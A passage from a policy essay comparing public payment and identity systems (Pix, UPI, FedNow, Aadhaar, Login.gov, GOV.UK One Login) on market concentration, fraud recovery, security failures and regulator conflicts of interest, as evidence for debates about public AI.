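FedNow has spread more slowly than Pix. PYMNTS's *Real-Time Payments* reported that more than 900 banks had signed up by August 2024, about a year after the launch. Sarkisyan puts the number of American commercial banks at more than 5,000, so this was probably less than a fifth of them. According to EPCOR's *The Instant Payments Shift* (2026), an account of an industry event, many institutions were using both systems by 2026, and the main question was how to offer instant payments well, not whether to offer them. But ordinary Americans have less contact with FedNow than Brazilians have with Pix, because institutions, companies and the government account for most of FedNow's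 use. Cards and checks still dominate everyday payments in the United States.

Compulsion probably explains some of this difference, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to say how much. Pix is free for individuals and works in shops, while FedNow is a service sold to banks, which decide what to offer their customers. Pix also arrived during a pandemic, when many Brazilians were opening accounts to receive emergency payments. Americans already had popular private payment services such as Zelle and Venmo. Central bank backing alone does not guarantee wide use, as the low early adoption of Mexico's CoDi showed.

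An advantage of the voluntary approach is that a bank unhappy with FedNow can use RTP instead. ICLE's *Central Banks and Real-Time Payments* argues that Brazil's central bank held back such private alternatives, including WhatsApp's payment service. But Brazil could have required large banks to offer Pix without keeping rivals out. Customers would then have had a system that reached almost everyone, and an alternative if it got worse.

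## Whether concentration returns elsewhere: UPI in India

In Brazil, Pix helped small banks take deposits from large ones. India's UPI opened a different market, for payment apps. Two American-owned apps now handle more than three-quarters of UPI payments, even though payment apps are free to use and all connect to the same system.

### The layers of UPI

Suppose a customer buys lunch for 300 rupees. She opens PhonePe, an app owned by Walmart, scans the restaurant's QR code and enters her PIN. PhonePe is not a bank, so it sends the request through a partner bank to a central switch. The switch directs her bank to take 300 rupees from her account and the restaurant's bank to add it to the restaurant's account. The restaurant doesn't need PhonePe, and the customer could have made the same payment with Google Pay.

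UPI has three layers. The bottom layer is the switch, a shared monopoly run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). The middle layer is the banks that hold people's money. According to PIB's *UPI* (2026), a government factsheet, 21 banks took part in the pilot in April 2016, and 741 were connected by July 2026. The top layer is the apps, and NPCI already listed more than 50 in 2021.

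*Digital Public Infrastructure and the Future of Digital Payments* (Mukherjee and Arkalji, 2026) contrasts UPI's design with older digital payment systems, which are often proprietary and don't work with one another. UPI's open standards let a newcomer reach every connected bank account without negotiating with hundreds of banks.

UPI payments grew from 83.8 billion in the year to March 2023 to 131.2 billion the next year and 185.9 billion the year after that, according to NPCI. In November 2026, UPI handled 24.7 billion payments, 21 percent more than a year earlier, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). UPI accounted for 86.7 percent of all payments in India in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6 percent of their value, because so many UPI payments are small.

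### Two apps with most of the payments

PhonePe and Google Pay have led the UPI app market for years, though their share is shrinking. Together they handled 77 percent of UPI payments in October 2026, down from 85.1 percent two years earlier, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). The table adds figures for November 2024 from Upadhyay's *PhonePe, G-Pay lead UPI in Nov; Flipkart's super.money overtakes Amazon Pay* and for November 2025 from the news site Entrackr. The last column gives the two apps' contribution to the Herfindahl index.

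| Month | PhonePe | Google Pay | Together | Contribution to the Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 85.1% | 3,670 |
| November 2024 | 47.8% | 36.8% | 84.6% | 3,640 |
| November 2025 | 45.6% | 34.4% | 80.0% | 3,260 |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77.0% | 3,050 |

The two leaders alone put the market far above the 1,800 mark for high concentration, and the other apps' shares would add a little more. But concentration has fallen, regardless of how the smaller apps split the rest of the market. Even if a single app had the remaining 23 percent in October 2026, the full index would be about 3,580, below what the two leaders alone contributed in October 2024.

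Most of the decline came from Google Pay. The smaller competitors include Paytm, which has long been third, and newer apps such as Navi, super.money and Cred. Payments outside the two leading apps rose from about 2.4 billion in November 2024 to 5.9 billion in October 2026. This increase was roughly 35 percent of the growth in all UPI payments over the period, so newcomers can win business. But PhonePe and Google Pay still accounted for most of the growth. In May 2026 they had 79.5 percent of payments by number and 82.7 percent by value, according to Grant Thornton's *India Payments Trends Report 2026* (2026).

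### Why an open system still has dominant apps

Users of any UPI app can pay each other, so people don't need to choose PhonePe or Google Pay just because everyone else has. The two apps' dominance must come from something else.

One likely cause is habit. Someone who has linked a bank account and used an app every day for years gains little by switching to another free app that does the same job. A new app can't attract users with a lower price because the price is already zero. It can offer cashback or other rewards, but these are expensive when the app earns nothing from an ordinary payment. Companies with rich owners could afford to spend heavily on attracting users early on, and now benefit from the habits this spending created.

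QR codes probably matter less than they seem to. Grant Thornton counts 785 million of them in May 2026, up from 192 million four years earlier. A PhonePe code in a shop advertises PhonePe and gives the company a relationship with the shop, but customers can scan the code with other apps.

Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, denies that the company's size keeps competitors out. He told a Business Standard conference that "my market share is not deterring people from investing" and that 600 million Indians had yet to join UPI. The growth of smaller apps partly supports his claim. However, a start-up that is free to enter the market may still struggle to make money, because it has to pay for advertising and staff long before it can profit from other services.

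NPCI's BHIM, a public app launched in December 2016, is the closest thing in India's UPI market to a public option. It lets people make UPI payments without a private app, but it handled only 391 million payments in the year to March 2025, or 0.2 percent of the total. Use then grew quickly, but BHIM's share was still only 0.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Being public and free gave BHIM no advantage over private apps that were also free.

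A public layer can open one market to competition and leave another concentrated. UPI's shared switch made it much easier to connect to banks, but it did not reduce the cost of attracting customers. The same concern applies to applications built on a public AI model.

### The 30 percent cap

NPCI tried to solve the problem with a rule. In November 2020, it announced that no outside app could handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments. NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) explains how the cap would work. An app's share is the number of payments its users make divided by all UPI payments, over the previous three months. Payments that its users receive don't count. As the share rises, NPCI gradually applies more pressure:

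- From 25 percent, the app and its partner banks get a warning.
- Above 27 percent, they have to show what they are doing to stay under the cap.
- Above 30 percent, the app must stop accepting new customers.

NPCI can soften the last step by granting an exemption of up to six months, which it can extend. During that time, an app may accept up to half of the people who try to sign up. Existing customers can still pay as usual. NPCI drafted a message for apps to send to the people they turn away, telling them they will "have to wait a while".

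But NPCI has never made PhonePe or Google Pay comply. It gave them until the end of 2022, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to December 31, 2026. As of November 30, 2026, Business Standard's sources expected a third extension, probably a shorter one, but NPCI had not made a decision. One source also said a higher cap was possible, though even a 40 percent cap would leave PhonePe about five points over.

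Google Pay might soon comply with the cap without any enforcement. Its market share fell 5.5 percentage points in two years and is now only 1.9 points above the cap. PhonePe's share fell 2.6 points and is still 15.1 points above the cap, a gap that would take almost 12 years to close at the same pace.

Enforcing the cap would not produce quick results either. If PhonePe stopped accepting new customers and its payments stayed at their October level of about 11.5 billion a month, its share would fall to 30 percent only when total UPI payments had grown from 25.5 billion to about 38.3 billion a month. At the current growth rate of 21 percent a year, that would take just over two years, or longer if PhonePe's existing customers kept using it more, as they probably would.

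The cap is also not very strict by the usual standards of competition policy. Two apps with 30 percent each would contribute 1,800 points to the Herfindahl index, and the other apps would add enough to keep the market highly concentrated.

A reasonable argument against enforcing the cap is that it would punish people for wanting a popular app. NPCI's main arguments for the cap are that new companies should have a chance to grow and that the system shouldn't depend too heavily on a few apps. Rahul Chari, PhonePe's co-founder and chief technology officer, replies that the risk to the system is "a solved engineering problem" because people can switch to another app. People who already have a second app set up can do that, but if PhonePe failed on a busy shopping day, millions of others would have to install one at the same time.

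NPCI is partly responsible for its own difficulty. It let private companies bring in most of UPI's users, and it now can't restrict those companies without inconveniencing the public. Each extension also makes the next deadline less believable. A cap would have been much easier to enforce before any app had reached it.

### Who pays for free payments

The cap is linked to a dispute over who pays for UPI. For more than six years, shops have paid no merchant fee, known in India as the merchant discount rate (MDR), on ordinary UPI payments. Banks and apps still have to pay for computers, staff and customer service, and government subsidies have covered only some of the cost. The rest has to come from the companies' other business, which is why ICLE thinks the zero fee favored Google and Walmart.

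The government began to change this in 2026. CNA's *India built world’s largest real-time payment system* (2026) reported in September that a change to India's payments law would allow fees on some UPI payments. A week later, the government announced a fee of 0.4 percent on payments of more than 2,000 rupees (about $21) to larger merchants. Analysts had expected 0.25 percent, according to Business Standard's *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026).

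Most payments would remain free. People could still send each other money at no charge, and small merchants that received less than 100,000 rupees a month through QR codes would be exempt. Some sectors, including telecoms, would pay only 5 rupees per transaction. For other large merchants, the fee would be capped at 300 rupees, according to IANS's *NPCI defers UPI MDR rollout until after Diwali, fintech stocks rebound* (2026), so a shop would pay the same fee on a payment of 75,000 rupees as on one of 200,000.

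Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026) reports that Dilip Asbe, NPCI's chief executive, expected the number of payments to hold up. He is probably right, but only about 4 percent of merchant payments are above 2,000 rupees, so the total would hardly change even if many of them moved to cash or cards. Those payments make up 67 percent of the value, so the value of UPI payments would be a better measure of whether shops and customers were avoiding the fee. A shop could also avoid it by splitting a 3,000-rupee bill into two payments.

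The fee was supposed to start on October 15. Retailers and a large stockbroker objected, and on October 13 NPCI postponed it until after Diwali (November 8), according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). An industry executive had suggested a January start, and Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) reported that the exemption might expand to businesses with annual sales of up to 4 million rupees. As of December 1, the fee still had no start date.

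Because NPCI has postponed the fee on shops, it is also likely to postpone the cap on large apps. One of Business Standard's sources said the decision on the cap would have been easier if the fee had already started. Smaller apps would supposedly use their fee income to attract customers, which would give people turned away by PhonePe a better alternative.

### Who would gain from the fee

Business Standard gives a breakdown of the fee but also reports that NPCI's notification left the sharing formula unclear. If the breakdown is right, a 5,000-rupee purchase at a large shop would carry a fee of 20 rupees. The customer's bank would get 8 rupees, the bank or payment company serving the shop would get 6, the customer's app would get 4 and the app's partner bank would get 2.

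Banks would gain the most, since the customer's bank and the app's partner bank would together take half of the fee. Companies that handle payments for shops, such as Paytm and Pine Labs, would also gain. Investors seem to agree, since Paytm's shares fell 5.5 percent and Pine Labs' fell 3 percent when news of a possible delay emerged on October 8, according to VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026).

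It is less clear that the fee would help small apps catch up. Business Standard puts the industry's potential revenue at 150 to 180 billion rupees, presumably per year. If apps received a fifth of this, they would share 30 to 36 billion rupees. PhonePe and Google Pay handled about 80 percent of UPI payments by value in August. If they had the same share of the payments that attract a fee, they would earn 24 to 29 billion rupees, and all other apps together would earn 6 to 7 billion.

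A small app might still benefit more relative to its size. At present, it can spend money to win a customer and earn nothing when she uses the app to buy a new phone. With the fee, it would get a small amount from each large purchase, which would make it easier to persuade investors to fund its growth. But the leading apps would also have more money to spend on keeping their customers. The fee would make the business more profitable for every app, which wouldn't necessarily make the market less concentrated.

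The politician Randeep Singh Surjewala instead proposed charging the dominant foreign-owned companies an annual fee of $50 million to $100 million, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026). This would target the companies that have gained the most from a free public system, without raising costs for shops. But if PhonePe and Google Pay each paid $100 million, the fee would raise only $200 million, compared with the $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion that Business Standard estimates for the merchant fee. A charge on the largest apps might therefore make more sense for limiting concentration than for funding UPI.

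The planned fee is nearly twice what Pix is estimated to cost Brazilian shops, but less than a fifth of what credit cards cost them. Indian shops would therefore keep much of the benefit of a cheap public system, especially as most of their UPI payments would remain free.

### Effects on lending and the wider economy

UPI may also have made it easier to borrow. A company that handles a shop's payments can use that relationship to offer the shop a loan, which Business Standard describes as a growing business. India is trying to open up lending in much the same way as payments. Its Unified Lending Interface, a separate system, gives lenders access to information such as land records, tax data and satellite images. It has 64 lenders, 78 percent more than a year earlier.

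This suggests that lenders find the shared system useful, but not that more people can borrow. Some of the 64 may be established lenders that would have made the same loans anyway. To measure UPI's own effect, researchers would need a comparison like Sarkisyan's for Brazil, perhaps between places where local banks joined UPI early and places where they joined late. They would also need to check whether any additional borrowers repaid their loans.

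Estimates for the whole economy are even harder to interpret. Mukherjee and Arkalji cite a forecast from Nasscom, India's technology industry association, and the consultancy Arthur D. Little that digital public infrastructure could add value equal to 2.9 to 4.2 percent of India's GDP by 2030. The figure is projected rather than measured, and it covers identity and data-sharing systems as well as payments.

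If payment apps become a main route to credit, their concentration will matter more than it does now. PhonePe and Google Pay can't charge people for ordinary UPI payments, but with loans, borrowers pay interest and lenders can pay the apps commissions. An app that chose which lenders its customers saw could favor those that paid it the most, even if their loans were more expensive.

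## Whether public operators are safer: identity checks and payment fraud

Advocates of public AI expect a public model to set a safety standard that private companies then have to match. This assumes that public operators meet high standards themselves, but a public system can be cheap and open and still be vulnerable to theft. Identity checks and payments can help test this assumption because some of the failures can be counted, such as wages that never arrive or fake accounts that pass inspection.

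### Two experiments with fingerprint checks in India

Some of India's welfare money never reaches the people it is meant for. Suppose a laborer in the national rural jobs program earns 100 rupees. A local official might report that she earned 150, pay her 90 and keep the other 60. Officials can also claim wages for people who did no work or don't exist.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested whether fingerprints could prevent this kind of theft. They worked with the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, which was introducing "smartcards" for the jobs program and pensions. To collect her money, a recipient puts her card into a portable device, which picks one of her fingers at random, scans it and compares the print with the one stored on the card. If the prints match, a bank's agent in the village gives her cash and a printed receipt.

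The economists used a lottery to decide which parts of eight districts would get the system first. Of 296 subdistricts, 112 got it soon after a survey in 2010, and 45 waited more than two years. The other 139 came in between, so that the researchers had time to compare the first two groups. In 2012, they sampled 8,774 households in those two groups.

By then, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts used the new system. Households there still earned 24 percent more from the jobs program, although the government spent no more. The share of money lost to theft fell by 12.7 percentage points (41 percent) for wages and 2.8 points (47 percent) for pensions. Workers received their wages six to ten days sooner, and more households got work, probably because officials could no longer invent laborers and had to find real ones. In the jobs program, the system cost about $4 million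 a year and prevented about $38.5 million in theft.

The same economists found a much worse result in the state of Jharkhand, where the government added Aadhaar fingerprint checks to the shops that distribute subsidized food. The experiment covered 132 subdistricts and about 15 million recipients. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less. In 2017, the state also began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them. Theft then fell, but so did the rations people received. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

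### Why similar technology helped in one state and did harm in the other

The most important difference was probably that people who couldn't pass the check had fewer ways around it in Jharkhand than in Andhra Pradesh. In Andhra Pradesh, the village agent still paid people without cards and recorded the payment by hand. Muralidharan and colleagues at first considered this a loophole, and it may have let some nonexistent workers remain listed. They found less theft only among people with cards, but people without cards also got their money faster, and there was no sign that the system had shut out the poorest. They concluded that it may have been wise to tolerate some fraud to avoid refusing people who were entitled to payment.

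Fingerprints were also better suited to the jobs program than to ration shops. If an official invents a worker, nobody can supply that worker's fingerprint. In a ration shop, a fingerprint shows that the customer came in, but the shopkeeper can still record 25 kilograms of grain and hand over 20.

Andhra Pradesh improved the service at the same time by letting workers collect their wages in their village instead of travelling to a post office. Jharkhand's customers still went to the same shop, but had to complete an extra step.

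Finally, Jharkhand tightened its rules in a way that made customers suffer for past thefts. Officials assumed that a shop still had any grain it had not recorded as distributed, and they reduced its next delivery accordingly. If the shopkeeper had already sold that grain illegally, customers received less. Theft in Andhra Pradesh declined more gradually, which also gave local officials less reason to sabotage the change.

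Neither experiment compared a public operator with a private one. Andhra Pradesh paid banks a 2 percent commission to deliver the money, and the banks hired technology companies, so private firms ran much of the successful system under the state's rules. The results show that a government can raise standards for everyone who handles its payments, and that a stricter check can make a program safer for taxpayers but worse for the people who depend on it.

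### Login.gov and the missing face check

The United States has a closer comparison between public and private operators. Login.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) launched in 2017, lets people use one account for many government websites. Federal agencies can use it to check people's identities, or they can buy the same service from private companies such as ID.me, so Login.gov is something like a public option for agencies.

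The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another federal body, published guidelines for these checks in the same year. For services that handle sensitive information, applicants have to show that they are the person on their identity document, for example by taking a selfie that a computer compares with their passport photo. Login.gov did not make this comparison, but its officials told other agencies that it met the standard.

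GSA's inspector general reported in March 2023 that officials had knowingly misled their customers and billed them more than $10 million, including for checks that fell short of the standard. Login.gov began offering a compliant version in October 2024, after an independent assessor certified it, according to GSA's *General Services Administration’s Login.gov announces certification of Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2)* (2024). This was seven years after the government published its standard. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* notes that ID.me and other private companies had complied well before Login.gov did.

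Twelve agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that Login.gov's failure to meet the standard was a problem. In GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025), agencies reported spending $209 million on private identity services from 2020 to 2023 and $32.5 million on Login.gov. These totals don't show which was cheaper, because the private companies would not share detailed prices. But they suggest that a public service doesn't automatically drive out private ones.

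Certification did not stop fraud either. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026) reports that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's certified checks by May 2025, and that the service's anti-fraud team expected later attempts to be far more sophisticated. Certification shows that a service carries out the required checks, but a skilled forger may still pass them.

### What auditors could learn about ID.me

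Much less is known about the private services, so they can't be assumed to have been safer. GAO asked Experian, ID.me, LexisNexis and Okta how they protected people's personal data, and all four declined to answer, citing business sensitivity. The auditors eventually got documents on ID.me and Okta from GSA, which had collected them for a separate security review, but got none on Experian or LexisNexis.

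Login.gov fully met four of the five data-protection practices the auditors examined, but it had not fully tested its backups, partly because it lacked a full security engineering team until January 2024. ID.me and Okta also largely followed the practices. On this limited evidence, the public service and the two private ones look fairly similar, and the public service's faults are better documented because its managers had to answer questions.

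FedScoop reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, committed $234.7 million to ID.me between June 2021 and April 2025 without documenting what the identity program was supposed to achieve or properly evaluating the results. ID.me's checks also let some fraudulent users through, and the company sends the IRS hourly reports of them. The IRS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included setting measurable goals and overseeing any AI used in the checks.

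Login.gov may now be more useful as an alternative to ID.me than as a model of good conduct. Nextgov's *IRS isn't sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) reports that ID.me is no longer the tax agency's only viable choice, and that the IRS told auditors in late 2024 that it was planning for possible use of Login.gov. Sitaraman and Pascal wanted governments to have this kind of alternative, but Login.gov had to meet the standard before it could provide one.

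Price still limits how many agencies will switch. GSA introduced new prices in July 2024 that it said could cut the cost of identity checks by up to 70 percent, but Biometric Update reports that many agencies still found private services cheaper for their needs.

### GOV.UK One Login loses its certificate

Britain's GOV.UK One Login is a similar account for government services. The government also has a "trust framework", a set of rules for digital identity services, and outside assessors decide who complies. The Office for Digital Identity and Attributes (OfDIA) keeps the official register. A company needs a certificate from an accredited assessor to join it, according to OfDIA's *What are valid certificates under the UK digital identity and attributes trust* (2025).

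One Login lost its certification in April 2025 because iProov, the supplier of the app's face checks, had let its own certificate expire. Ian Murray, a technology minister, confirmed the loss that October in a parliamentary answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Assessors recertified iProov's services on October 16. The assessor Kantara later recertified One Login, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK One Login regains DIATF certification by Kantara but role questions linger*. The lapse lasted at least six months.

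One Login's cybersecurity record is more worrying than a supplier's expired certificate, which is not evidence of a break-in. The government's cyber resilience framework sets out 39 outcomes for a secure service. One Login met five in 2024 and was still 18 short when Biometric Update published *One Login 18 steps short of complying with UK national cybersecurity framework*. A 2023 assessment identified five "extremely high" risks. By 2025, the team had reduced three to medium and one to high, but the fifth had not changed.

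Britain was unusual in letting an assessor take away a government service's certificate as well as a private company's, but the penalty was much weaker for the government. A private company without a certificate can't get onto the register, and customers may then choose a competitor. One Login kept running after its certificate lapsed, and people who needed it for a public service could not switch to another provider.

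### Private providers fear the government's wallet

The British government had encouraged private identity companies to get certified and compete to offer digital identity and age checks. It then announced its own app, the GOV.UK Wallet, which could do some of the same work. Certified companies feared that the government would crush them, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt pushes online safety regulations but commits major fumble*. Biometric Update's *One trust question for GOV.UK One Login answered, another raised* reports that some also argued people would not trust a system that forced them to use government software.

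The companies have an interest in saying this, and their fears are not evidence of lost sales. American agencies kept buying from private companies after Login.gov launched. But the British companies face more risk if the government makes its own app the normal way to prove identity, because a better product would not help them much.

They also had reason to doubt that the government would regulate neutrally, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible both for One Login and for regulating the private services. Biometric Update's *UK gov’t proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans* reports that the government has since decided to close the department and cancelled a separate plan for a national digital ID, while One Login and the private framework continue. The closure could be an opportunity to give the two roles to different bodies.

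### How Pix recovers stolen money

Payments in Brazil's Pix system arrive within seconds, so a scammer who persuades somebody to send 1,000 reais can move the money through several accounts before the victim realizes what has happened. These accounts often belong to people who lend or sell access to them.

Pix has had a special refund mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials MED, since 2021. Under the original version, the victim's bank reported the fraud to the bank that had received the money. If that bank agreed, it marked its customer as a fraudster in Pix's central directory and returned whatever was left in the account. According to Tribuna de Minas, a Brazilian newspaper, the main flaw was that banks could block money only in the first account, which scammers could easily empty.

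*Contribution to MED 2.0* (2024), by the consumer group Idec, reports, citing the central bank, that banks refunded only 9 percent of requests in 2023. The number of requests rose from 1.5 million in 2022 to 2.5 million in 2023, and reached 1.6 million in the first five months of 2024. Pix use was also growing quickly, so individual payments were not necessarily becoming riskier. Even four million requests a year would be only one for every 20,000 payments Pix carried in 2025.

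The new version, which became compulsory in February 2026, follows the money further. Presentations by Banco Central do Brasil, the central bank, set out the process:

1. The victim disputes the payment, usually through a button in her bank's app.
2. Her bank opens a recovery case in the central directory.
3. The directory traces the money from the original payment through the accounts that received it afterward.
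4. The system asks the banks that hold those accounts to block the money, and they investigate the suspected fraud.
5. The victim's bank requests refunds from the accounts where money remains.

Suppose the scammer leaves 100 reais in the first account, sends 500 to a second and sends 400 to a third. The 500 reais are still in the second account when the banks block it, but somebody has withdrawn the 400 from the third in cash. If the banks confirm the fraud, the victim can recover six times as much under the new rules:

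| Account | Stolen money left, in reais | Recoverable under the old rules | Recoverable under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Speed still matters because tracing can't recover money once it has been withdrawn as cash. A bank that receives a suspicious payment can also hold it for up to 72 hours while it investigates, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. The mechanism covers fraud and banks' operational errors, but not payments a customer sends to the wrong person, as the local news site Itabira Online notes.

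Tracing stolen money can also harm innocent people. If a scammer spends it on a phone, the trail leads to the shop, which may have done nothing wrong. Banks therefore have to investigate before they return the money, and automatic refunds might repeat Jharkhand's mistake of reducing fraud in a way that harms honest people.

### Why one rule could reach every bank

No bank could have built this system alone. The victim's bank can see that money went to an account at another bank, but not where it went next. If only some banks took part, scammers would open their accounts at the others. Pix has about 790 institutions, so a rule that covered 99 percent of them would still leave about eight that scammers could use to hide stolen money.

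The central bank solved both problems by requiring every bank and payment company in Pix to adopt the new process. It had already made them put a dispute button in their apps. Febraban, the Brazilian banks' association, proposed tracing beyond the first account in June 2024, according to Tribuna de Minas, so the idea did not have to come from the state. The central bank contributed by making the proposal binding on banks that might otherwise have avoided the cost.

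Private operators such as Visa and Mastercard can do something similar, because their member banks must follow their rules for disputed payments. The advantage therefore comes from controlling a network that banks need to use, whether the owner is public or private. Brazil's central bank has somewhat more power than a card company because it can also stop large banks from leaving.

### The theft through a software supplier

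Central control did not protect Pix from weak suppliers. Many small institutions connect to the central bank through an outside technology company. At the end of June 2025, thieves stole hundreds of millions of reais through one of these companies, C&M Software. Police arrested a C&M employee who they said had sold his login details to the thieves.

The thieves took the money from accounts that financial institutions hold at the central bank to settle payments, not from ordinary customers' accounts. With access to the supplier, they could send payment orders that appeared to come from its clients, so they didn't need to break into the central bank's own computers. The system carried out the orders within seconds, as designed.

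Banco Central do Brasil (2022) lists C&M as a member of a Pix security group that was working on how to certify compliance with the system's security manual. Taking part in that work evidently did not ensure that the company met the standard.

The central bank tightened its rules in September 2025. It capped transfers at 15,000 reais (about $2,800) for institutions that connected through outside suppliers or did not yet have its authorization. Stealing 500 million reais would take more than 33,000 transfers of that size, which would make the theft easier to notice. Some institutions had been allowed to use Pix before the central bank authorized them. Those that had joined since July 2024 now had to apply for authorization between January and May 2026, according to Banco Central do Brasil (2025). The bank also restricted who could take responsibility for unauthorized members.

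These changes made Pix safer by making it less open. Easy entry helped small banks compete with large ones, but each new member, and each supplier it uses, gives attackers another possible way in. A central operator can change the balance between openness and security for everyone within a few months. It also set the original balance, so when it is too lenient, the whole system is exposed.

### Who checks the operator

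Pix's refund rules spread quickly because no institution could offer Pix without accepting them. By contrast, the public services Login.gov and One Login both kept operating when they did not comply with the American and British identity standards that covered them. An operator that controls access can make participants follow a standard, but someone outside the operator has to make sure that the operator meets it too.

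Login.gov improved under outside pressure from an inspector general who exposed its false claims, auditors who repeatedly examined its weaknesses, and agencies that could buy from ID.me instead. Progress was slow because auditors can only recommend changes. By July 2026, GSA had acted on all but one of GAO's recommendations from 2024 and 2025. It still had not agreed with other agencies on deadlines for fixing their technical problems.

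The same pressure could work on private companies if the government made access to their records a condition of its contracts. The four companies that turned the auditors away were selling identity checks to the federal government, which could have refused to buy from them.

Brazil's central bank is harder to check because it runs the Pix payment system, writes the rules and supervises the banks. It can force banks to fix weaknesses, but they have no comparable power to make it strengthen rules they consider too weak. An independent assessor could help, particularly if it could publish its findings and require corrections.

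Outside evidence can also protect a good system from people who want to end it. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who were losing money because of the smartcards passed complaints about them to political leaders but rarely mentioned the benefits. The state nearly scrapped the program in 2013. It kept the cards partly because of the experiment's results and a survey in which 90 percent of jobs-program recipients who had used the new system said they preferred it to the old one.

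## Whether the state abuses or loses control of what it runs

Brazil's central bank can use its power to improve security at every bank, but a public operator could also abuse such power. It might favor its own service over competitors, or let officials use the system to coerce and watch people. It might also lose control as banks, companies or foreign governments push it toward their own interests. Pix, UPI and Aadhaar provide evidence on all of these dangers. For AI, the best evidence so far comes from private models, because governments have begun to influence the answers of models they don't own.

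### Brazil's suspension of WhatsApp payments

In June 2020, Facebook announced a pilot service that would let Brazilians send each other money through its messaging app WhatsApp. Transfers would be free for people with a debit card and an account at one of four partner institutions. A week later, the central bank issued a rule requiring its approval for any new payment scheme that might disrupt ordinary payments, and immediately used the rule to suspend WhatsApp's service.

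The bank said it wanted to "preserve an adequate competitive environment" and keep payments fast, secure, open and cheap. ICLE finds this hard to believe. It argues that removing a competitor is an odd way to protect competition, and that the department that regulated payment networks was also developing Pix. It concludes that the bank created the rule specifically to stop WhatsApp from launching first.

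The central bank's stated reasons have some merit. WhatsApp was already on most Brazilians' phones, but at first only customers of its four partners could have used it for payments. Sarkisyan's comparison of older payment systems suggests that a convenient service limited to a few banks can make banking more concentrated. ICLE argues that WhatsApp's service would almost certainly have expanded. It had nine partner banks by the time it launched, while more than 95 percent of Brazil's banks joined Pix within two months.

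The bank's later conduct is harder to defend. It approved WhatsApp's service nine months after the suspension, when Pix had been running for four months, and did not allow credit card payments through WhatsApp until April 2023. Fear of a closed network can't easily explain the credit card restriction, because by then Pix connected almost every bank in the country.

WhatsApp finally launched payments in Brazil in May 2021, but they never caught on. Some people in the industry blame the delay, according to a France 24 report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *How Brazil’s New Digital Payments System Managed to Enrage (and Terrify)*. Indian regulators also held WhatsApp back, first limiting it to one million users in 2018. They removed the last limit in December 2024, but three months later WhatsApp still handled only 0.37 percent of UPI payments. The late start is probably not the whole explanation,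 since newer Indian apps such as Navi have won business from the leaders.

The sequence of events doesn't prove what the central bank intended. But people still argue about whether it acted honestly, because it suspended WhatsApp payments when it was about to launch Pix, its own payment system. A regulator without a payment system would have faced a debate about the merits of the suspension instead.

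Less than two months after the suspension, the Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020) formally established Pix and made participation compulsory for some institutions. Galípolo, the bank's president, maintains that the bank's control keeps Pix neutral. In bne IntelliNews' *Brazil’s Pix stays public despite US pressure* (2025), he compares Pix to "a kind of highway where anyone can drive" if they follow the rules. That fairly describes how banks use Pix, but in 2020 the central bank was also deciding which other payment systems could launch.

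### A bank-owned rule-maker in India

NPCI, which operates UPI, has a similar conflict of interest. *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* (2024), a case study of the company, explains that Indian law requires public-sector banks to own at least 51 percent of such an operator. NPCI also runs India's cash machine network, a card network called RuPay and the BHIM payment app. It writes rules for PhonePe and Google Pay, which compete with BHIM.

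There is little sign that BHIM has benefited. Enforcing the 30 percent cap on large apps would have sent BHIM some new customers, but NPCI has repeatedly postponed the cap, and BHIM's share of payments was still below 1 percent at the end of 2025.

The accusation is more plausible for cards. ICLE accuses India's central bank of creating rules that favor RuPay and UPI, and American trade officials have raised similar concerns. When the government opened basic bank accounts for the poor, 310 million of the 424 million account holders received a RuPay card. RuPay's lower costs were a good reason to choose it, but Visa and Mastercard did not get the same opportunity to reach these customers.

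It is also unclear who controls NPCI. The company is formally independent, but a 2007 law gives the central bank final authority. *Digital Sovereignty and Payments* found that NPCI's board has no committee on access for the poor and that no civil society organization is part of its formal governance, although its structure allows for one. The study warns that NPCI could fall under the influence of the groups with enough money and staff to take part.

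If anyone other than the state is steering NPCI, it is most likely the banks that own it. Under the reported formula for UPI's planned merchant fee, banks would receive at least half of the money. That share could reflect their influence over NPCI, or just that they do much of the work. The government, not NPCI, changed the law to allow fees.

To reduce its dependence on NPCI, which it feared had become too big to fail, India's central bank invited companies to apply for licenses to run rival payment networks. The Indian telecom company Reliance Jio bid in a group with Facebook and Google, and Amazon led another group. Critics objected that the winners might gain power over the banks, which big technology companies currently need in order to reach UPI. The central bank put the plan on hold in August 2021, reportedly over data security concerns. Competition would have made NPCI less powerful,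 but the likely competitors were some of the companies that UPI was supposed to keep in check.

### How Aadhaar became hard to avoid

Enrolling in Aadhaar was voluntary when India issued the first numbers in 2010, but officials soon began requiring one for benefits. The Supreme Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. In 2015, it limited the use of Aadhaar to a short list of programs, including subsidized food and cooking fuel.

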